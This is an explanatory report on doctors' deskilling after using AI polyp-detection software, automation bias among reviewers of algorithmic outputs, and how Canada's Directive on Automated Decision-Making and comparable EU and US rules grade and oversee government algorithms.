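### Before and after the software arrived in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. After the introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date, as part of a larger trial, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction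 with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

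Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about 21 per cent of its earlier level. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six in the earlier period. This suggests that the missing growths were mostly less dangerous ones, but the numbers are too small to be reassuring, and nobody knows how many of those growths would have become cancers.

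### Was AI the cause?

The trial randomised whether the software was on or off after it arrived, but not whether examinations took place before or after its arrival. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The most serious rival explanation is probably that busier doctors withdrew the camera faster and saw less, but the researchers had no record of withdrawal times.

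The last row of the table shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the centres owned it. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software adds about eight percentage points. The drop makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection in every examination that winter. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that using AI made doctors worse at working without it. On their reading, earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because they compared it with doctors it had already affected. The three rates fit either explanation, and the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could also be chance.

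Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But the researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 39 missing patients. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance. The difference may have nothing to do with sex, because doctors who have had an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three, whatever equipment they use.

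### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is quicker and needs no laboratory test, but it relies on the doctor's estimate of size. Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

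The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out moderate deskilling. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but almost all of the apparent gain over the first phase came about because the doctors with the highest rates did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase.

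The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software.

A larger Japanese study did not find a decline even while doctors were using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

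A published reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different result in the same data. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, and patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so unrecorded differences between them may explain part of the gap.

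Taken together, these studies give a reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but they do not establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill.

### Losing attention and losing practice

A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like, especially while still doing nearly half of all examinations without AI. If the software did cause the decline in Poland, the doctors were probably searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help.

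Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter replying to the Polish study, describe a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as making sure the camera has covered every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails or gives misleading results.

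In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why those skills are difficult to keep, writing about chemical plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave a person to handle the rest, including the moments when the machine fails. An operator who only watches loses skill through lack of practice, but usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

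People are also poorly suited to monitoring. According to the research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

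An official who approves AI-drafted refusals is in a similar position. If 98 out of 100 drafts are sound, the official mostly agrees, but has to recognise the two bad ones using knowledge they had no reason to use on the other 98.

### Three kinds of loss

People can forget a skill they once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports on accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When their firm took the system away, they could no longer do several routine tasks. Someone who has forgotten a task can often relearn it, and a colleague may remember how to do it.

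A beginner who starts with the tool may never learn the task. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, Lenharo reports. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the assistant's work. The quiz measured what the engineers had learned from one task, so it can't show how well they would program after a few years.

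AI does not always have this effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with detection software with doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the first group did better in their later independent colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors. Still, drawing a box around a growth the trainee has missed is a form of teaching, whereas people can accept finished code without learning anything from it.

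An organisation can also lose a skill when the people who have it leave, even if none of them has forgotten anything. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The same could happen in government. In the Arkansas home-care programme, a nurse who joined after 2016 would never have had to judge how many hours someone needed. Once the older nurses retired, switching the formula off would not be enough to restore the old way of working.

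Some skills are not worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. This reasoning applies less well to judging disputed benefit claims, because somebody has to know how to decide appeals as long as people have a right to make them.

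### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent. Experience helped a great deal in those cases, so if juniors never build it up, hospitals will have fewer people able to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

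Explaining the model's answers did little to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors in the largest experiment of this kind. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, the map often highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the group without maps could have been due to chance.

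*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviewed earlier research and found that explanations can even increase misplaced reliance on AI. Many experts find them frustrating and ignore them. Giving reasons to the person affected by a decision can still be useful, because that person may be able to check them. Marta, the phone customer in the earlier example, could check a reported unpaid bill against her tenancy agreement, but a heat map gives a doctor no separate fact to check.

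Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The study was observational, so other differences between the cases may have contributed to the result. It suggests that reviewers need their own source of information more than an explanation of how the model works.

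### Green's case against oversight rules

Results like the radiologists' lead Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, to distrust the usual legal safeguard, human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. These policies are based on the assumption that people can do this effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

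Green also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can do more harm than none. An agency that could not defend using an unreliable algorithm without human oversight may get it approved by promising that a person will check the results. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the system goes live.

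Robodebt fits the argument well because the manual step added in 2017 made the scheme easier to defend but didn't make the debts more accurate.

One reply is that the danger is real but depends on how oversight is designed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the criticism that oversight may be a "mere vehicle to legitimize imperfect AI systems", and asks under what conditions it reduces risk. The answer depends on the technology, the person and the workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements from this line of research: the overseer must be able to change the outcome, understand enough about the situation, have self-control and intend to do the job properly. The last two go beyond the file, time, competence and authority discussed earlier, because a reviewer who has all of those can still stop paying attention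 in a job that Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible".

This reply is sound, but listing conditions doesn't stop an agency from claiming to meet them. Green's demand for evidence in advance is therefore the more useful part of the argument. An agency could give its reviewers 100 old cases, with mistakes planted in 20 of the drafts, and publish how many they caught. If they caught only six, people would have little reason to rely on the agency's promise of human review.

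Green's proposal is weaker on individual mistakes. Public approval of a sound system would not correct a false entry in one person's record, and the Allegheny staff show that reviewers can sometimes notice such errors. Adding Green's test to the right of appeal makes more sense than replacing one with the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one", so the people who set reviewers' caseloads may have more influence on oversight than those who design their screens.

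### Ways to keep the skill

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Several proposals are worth trying, and there is some evidence about their likely effects.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend scheduled work with AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish centres were, in effect, already having doctors work regularly without AI. After the software was introduced, it was off for 47 per cent of examinations, and detection fell in those examinations. Unaided work may stop doctors forgetting how to search, but it doesn't guarantee that they will search as hard as before.

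Evidence from aviation suggests that people should be selective about which skills they practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still mostly handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For a benefits official, the equivalent mental task would be working out a claim from the evidence, which matters more than remembering how to fill in the form.

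Unaided work also means more missed adenomas. If software adds three percentage points to the detection rate and a clinic switches it off for one examination in ten, about three patients in every thousand will have an adenoma missed that the software would have helped find. If it adds eight points, about eight will. Clinics could avoid some of these misses, and assess individual doctors sooner, by testing doctors on recorded videos with known growths. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after, while the doctors in that study averaged 76 unaided examinations each over both periods.

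**Deciding first.** A reviewer can write down a provisional answer before seeing the machine's. Reviewers then practise on every case, and the agency has a record of how often they changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The method protects independent judgment but can make people stubborn, a risk an agency could reduce by sending every disagreement with the AI to a second reviewer. Deciding first would be too slow for every routine renewal, but it suits appeals and the diagnoses in AI-drafted medical notes.

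Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener whether she caught them. Agencies could similarly plant errors in drafted decisions, as long as they removed the planted cases before any letter went out. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. That matters when a pilot has to rely on a system within seconds, but somewhat less trust may be an improvement for an official who signs refusals. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as an omitted document or the wrong occupation code, or staff would learn to spot only the fakes.

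**Rotation through appeals.** Staff who make or approve first decisions could spend a few weeks a year helping with appeals, though never on their own cases. This could help because, as Bainbridge pointed out, working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. An official who refuses claims rarely learns which refusals were wrong, because most people don't appeal and another office handles the appeals of those who do. On appeals, she would hear from people such as Daniel, whose payslips disproved his debt. An agency could test whether this makes officials better at catching a machine's errors by rotating half of a team and then giving everyone the same set of planted mistakes.

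In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and formal tests of competence. They worry particularly about flat growths called serrated lesions, which are harder to see and were not included in the Polish study's detection rate. Banner Health, an American hospital group, also scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

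Keeping AI away from trainees altogether would be hard to justify, since it was the less experienced Norwegian doctors who found more polyps with it. A trainee could instead inspect a stretch of bowel without the software, then go over it again with the software on. She would get practice and learn from any growths she found only on the second pass, and the patient would still get the software's help. The second pass would make the examination longer, so the hospital would have to book fewer patients on training days.

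## Canada's directive: grading decisions by their effects

Good reviewers cost money, so an agency has to choose which decisions they review. Canada's federal government chooses by using a questionnaire to score each system's risk. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Under the directive, a department scores each system before launching it. The score puts the system in one of four levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision.

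The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, openness and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, as *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, notes.

### What the directive covers

The directive covers systems that a federal department uses on real people to replace or assist human judgement in decisions that could affect their rights, privileges or interests. The department must have acquired or significantly changed the system after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 departments. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefit, or to national security systems.

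The directive can cover a system whatever technology it uses. A set of fixed rules counts if people used judgement to write them, so the Arkansas home-care formula would have been covered. But the guide excludes software that only does calculations or applies clear criteria from a law, such as a minimum age of 18.

This exemption has two weaknesses. Officials may believe they are applying the law when they are not. Robodebt's unlawful averaging looked like a simple calculation, and a department could have claimed the exemption for it. The recorded facts can also be wrong, even when the rule is clear. A program that refuses everyone under 18 can refuse a 40-year-old if a clerk mistypes her year of birth.

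### From 65 questions to one level

The questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum for each part: 55 points for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact part covers effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them.

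The directive describes the levels mainly by these effects, but the total score determines the level. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would get 60 points for them, which is 36 per cent of the maximum and only enough for Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other parts to reach Level III. A complex model that uses sensitive data would easily get those points, but a simple, well-documented program that stops someone's only income might not.

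Two scoring rules can lower the level further. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points, so a department that knows little about a vendor's product may get a lower score. Departments also answer 41 questions about safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, and one that earns at least 80 per cent of the points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, would then drop to 48 per cent and move from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

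Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but an audit trail does not replace a person who can consider new evidence before a refusal. It would be safer to set a minimum level, such as Level III, for any system that can refuse someone income, care or legal status, whatever its data score.

### What each level requires

The table follows the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government renumbered some clauses before adopting them, so the final wording may differ in places.

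| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Slight, brief and easily reversed | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, possibly ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high, perpetual and irreversible |
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same as Level I | Also directs people to the general explanation | Same as Level III |
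| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | Staff check quality and can override the system, but need not see each case | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
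| Testing | For accuracy and bias before launch, with monitoring afterwards | Same | Same | Same |
| Recourse | Information on how to challenge the decision, by a route that is timely, effective and easy to use | Same | Same | Same |
| Who approves the launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice at Level I. The draft also added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to use those records to find and correct problems. Australia's welfare department needed a rule like this during Robodebt.

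The explanation of a refusal must give the main factors behind the system's output and describe how officers used that output. This is close to the explanation CK won from the Austrian credit agency. Recourse is the same at every level, which is sensible because a challenge may be the first sign that a department has graded a system too low. The requirement for human involvement is weaker than it looks because, although staff must have training and the power to override the system, the table of requirements sets no minimum time for a case and no limit on caseloads.

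### Four tasks, graded

Suppose Nadia, a cook in Halifax, claims employment insurance after losing her job. The grades below follow the directive's descriptions of effects, but a real department would have to complete the questionnaire.

| Task | Does the directive apply? | What a mistake could do | Grade by effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an appointment reminder | No | She misses an appointment and has to rebook | None |
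| Approving her complete claim automatically | Only if the software replaces or assists judgement | She gets the wrong amount and may have to repay some of it | I or II |
| Refusing her claim | Yes, unless the software only applies a clear legal rule | She has no income for weeks or months | III |
| Summarising her file for the officer who refuses it | Yes | The same loss, because the officer relies on a false summary | III |

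Sending the reminder is a clerical task that doesn't affect anyone's rights. It could still do harm if it gave the wrong date and the department closed the claim because the claimant missed the appointment. The best protection is to let her rebook before the department closes her claim. Nobody then needs to check every reminder.

If the program approves her claim, the directive doesn't cover it if it only compares her hours of work with the legal minimum, but does if it also judges whether she had a good reason for leaving her job. Either way, she gets her money sooner and has little to contest. The most likely harm is that the department overpays her and later wants the money back, when she may already have spent it on rent.

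Back pay can replace the money Nadia lost when her claim was refused, but it can't undo an eviction. The longer an appeal takes, the less reversible the refusal is, so a department that decides appeals in a week has a better case for a low grade than one that takes six months. The directive grades the whole system, so a program that both approves and refuses claims gets one grade for both. A department could avoid this by having the program only approve claims and send the rest to staff.

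The Government of Canada's guide specifically includes software that summarises a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility. The immigration department's strategy, published in the month the department refused Kémy Adé, places summaries outside the decision-making process. Under the guide's wording, that is wrong when an officer uses a summary to decide a case.

The directive does not fully specify how an officer should check a summary. At Level III, people must review the system's "decisions or recommendations", and a summary may be neither. The officer who refuses Nadia could therefore make the final decision without opening her documents and still meet the rule.

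Drafting tools are harder to classify. If software suggests reasons before the officer has decided, it assists judgement and the directive applies. If it writes the letter afterwards, it arguably does not assist judgement, and the guide excludes document drafting that doesn't affect anyone's rights. But Nadia relies on the letter to decide whether to appeal, and she can lose the appeal if the letter misstates the reason. The government should state that the directive covers any tool that writes the reasons for a refusal.

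### What departments have published

Departments must publish their assessments, but few have appeared. The public list had 18 entries in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had a public assessment. Many of these tools may not have needed one, either because they don't help with decisions about people or because they predate the directive. The 4 per cent is therefore not a compliance rate, which would count only the tools that needed an assessment.

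When World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* examined the published assessments, nearly half concerned the immigration department. Others cover veterans' disability benefits and the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, which lets people under immigration conditions check in from a distance. New assessments still appear, including one from March 2026 for an assistant that helps staff handle public servants' pay (Government of Canada, *GC HR and Pay*, 2026).

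In November 2025 the government also published a register of AI systems. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 organisations. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few mentioned a completed impact assessment. Chinook, a tool used by immigration officers, did not appear under that name, perhaps because the immigration department does not regard it as AI.

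Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Nadia could learn from the register that a department uses a certain program, but not whether the program handled her claim, what it showed the officer or how to challenge it. The study covers what departments wrote in the register, not how they work. The register rarely describes training for officers, but they may still receive it.

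The government assembled the register from existing records and presents it as an early version for gathering feedback. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) describes its purpose as telling Canadians where and how the government uses AI. The government consulted the public from January to March 2026 and planned to publish a report on the responses that autumn. Its original commitment, in the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, was more ambitious and promised information on how departments trained their models, checked quality and dealt with bias. But the target for completing this step required only a basic register built from existing data, and the government marked the step complete in December 2025.

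People could use a register to find out where to start an appeal, though it can't replace the appeal itself. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommends linking entries to the published assessments. Each refusal letter could also link to the entries for the tools staff used on that case.

Even with a better register, it would be unclear who can enforce the directive. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke. A North Carolina state framework, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. Canada's directive is likewise an internal government policy, not a statute. Nadia can ask a court to review an unreasonable refusal, but she has no clear way to make the department redo a doubtful impact assessment.

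### Lists instead of scores

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems for deciding on public benefits, jobs, credit and asylum. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, outlines the duties that apply to listed uses. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight, and public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. A benefits agency therefore can't reduce its obligations by scoring well on data, but these duties don't apply to a harmful use that lawmakers left off the list.

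Article 6 of the Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents by type. It also covers software that improves finished human work, detects departures from past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

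The provider is the first to judge whether its product is exempt. It might present Nadia's summary as mere preparation, although a summary that leads an officer to refuse her claim has plainly influenced the outcome. Canada's guide is clearer because it names summaries. The classification also affects the right to an explanation in Article 86, which depends on the same list.

American state laws tend to define important decisions by subject. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, covers decisions that give or deny someone things such as loans, housing, insurance, education, work or health care. If a company based the decision on profiling, the person can question the result, learn the reason and have the company reconsider the decision if the data was wrong. This right to contest applies to companies but not to state agencies.

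California's privacy regulations use a similar but shorter list of "significant decisions". They took effect in January 2026, and companies already using automated decision systems have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on them. Those rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who understands the output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the result. This test is demanding, but a company that meets it avoids the rules even if the software's summary was false.

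Such definitions are still changing. Gaikwad and colleagues report that Colorado passed a law on consequential decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026.

### Approving by machine, refusing by hand

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and three Stanford colleagues see an opportunity to fully automate approval of health insurance requests that clearly meet the rules, so that human reviewers could concentrate on complex cases. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises their argument. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93 per cent of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023, so software could spare many patients a wait. Mello and colleagues worry much more about denials, because the people who review the software's recommendations may lack the time, expertise and incentives to do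 it well.

This is a good default because a patient who gets everything she asked for rarely needs an explanation or an appeal. It also doesn't require elaborate scoring. But it can go wrong in several ways.

Some approvals put other people at risk. Canada's scope guide lists permission to sell a medicine as an example of an administrative decision. A wrong refusal hurts the company and patients who need the drug, while a wrong approval may injure thousands of people who took no part in the process. Wrongly granting a gun licence or a permit to discharge waste into a river can also harm outsiders. The applicant won't appeal an approval, and the people in danger may not know about it.

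Approving one person can also mean refusing another, for instance when 400 people apply for 50 subsidised flats. Some approvals are partly refusals. Arkansas approved 32 hours of home care a week for Tammy Dobbs, who had been getting 56. An agency should treat any award below what the person asked for or previously received as a refusal.

The software can also influence how people decide the cases it leaves to them. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests, of which 930 deserve approval, and the software correctly approves 800. Reviewers then see the other 200, of which 130 deserve approval. Reviewers who take the software's failure to approve a request as a bad sign may refuse some of those 130. To test for this, the insurer could send reviewers a random sample of the requests the software would have approved, mixed in with the rest, and check whether they approve them.

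Patients with unusual conditions or incomplete records will wait longer even if reviewers treat them fairly. An insurer should therefore track how long people wait for a human decision as well as how many requests it approves.

### Many small mistakes

Grading each decision by its effect on one person can miss a large total harm. If a program underpays 400,000 people by C$3 a week, each loses C$156 a year and together they lose more than C$62 million. Each decision still fits Level I, because its effect on any one person is slight, brief and easy to reverse. Appeals probably won't expose the fault either, because hardly anyone will appeal over C$3 a week.

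A program for sorting employment insurance work shows how this might happen. It is meant to find cases where a recalculation "will not result in any change", according to a description quoted by Das and colleagues. The Government of Canada's published assessment, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gives it 30 points and Level I. That grade may well be right, since a single mistake probably involves a small sum. But if the program wrongly sets aside a case, the claimant may get her money late or never, depending on whether staff return to the case. She would have no refusal to appeal and might not know she was owed anything.

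The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing assessments more often for systems that handle many cases. That will help only if someone also checks actual cases. If a fault affects one payment in 200, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty payment. Checking the sample would cost much less than reviewing every payment, and once the department found a fault, it could search for the other people affected.

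### Harmless steps that settle the outcome together

Before an officer opens Nadia's claim, one program may have read her employer's form and entered the reason she left. Others may have checked that the form was complete, sorted her claim into the slow queue, retrieved her earlier records and written the summary. If each step is right for 98 per cent of claimants and mistakes occur independently, about one claimant in ten has a mistake somewhere in the file. The officer formally makes the whole decision but may see only what the programs have selected.

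The directive covers tools that make one decision in a series but leaves out clerical checks. A department also completes the questionnaire for one project at a time, so each tool can get a reasonable grade without anyone testing how the tools work together. For example, a completeness check that looks clerical could return Nadia's form because of a blank field. If she then misses the deadline, she loses her benefit before any officer has considered her claim.

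Sorting can also affect the result even when officers make every final decision. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk groups, partly by nationality, and officers examined the higher-risk groups more closely. *When is a decision automated* reports that the practice was unknown until two campaigning organisations challenged it in 2020. Suppose 5 per cent of applications in every group have a fault that justifies refusal. If officers find 80 per cent of the faults in the group they examine closely and 40 per cent in the others, they will refuse 4 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the rest. These refusal rates would seem to confirm that the first group was riskier.

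Canada's border agency uses a system called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. Das and colleagues found that the register contains almost nothing on how officers review those flags. An assessment of the system should cover what happens to people after a flag, including those officers stop and then clear.

A department could grade the whole path from the application to the letter by the worst outcome it can produce. It could then run a few hundred old claims through every step and compare the results with careful decisions staff had made from the original documents. The Level III rules should apply to steps whose mistakes the officer can't see or undo. Applying them to every reminder and form check would be excessive. An officer who has Nadia's documents can correct a bad summary, but can't correct anything if an earlier program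 has already closed her claim over a blank field.
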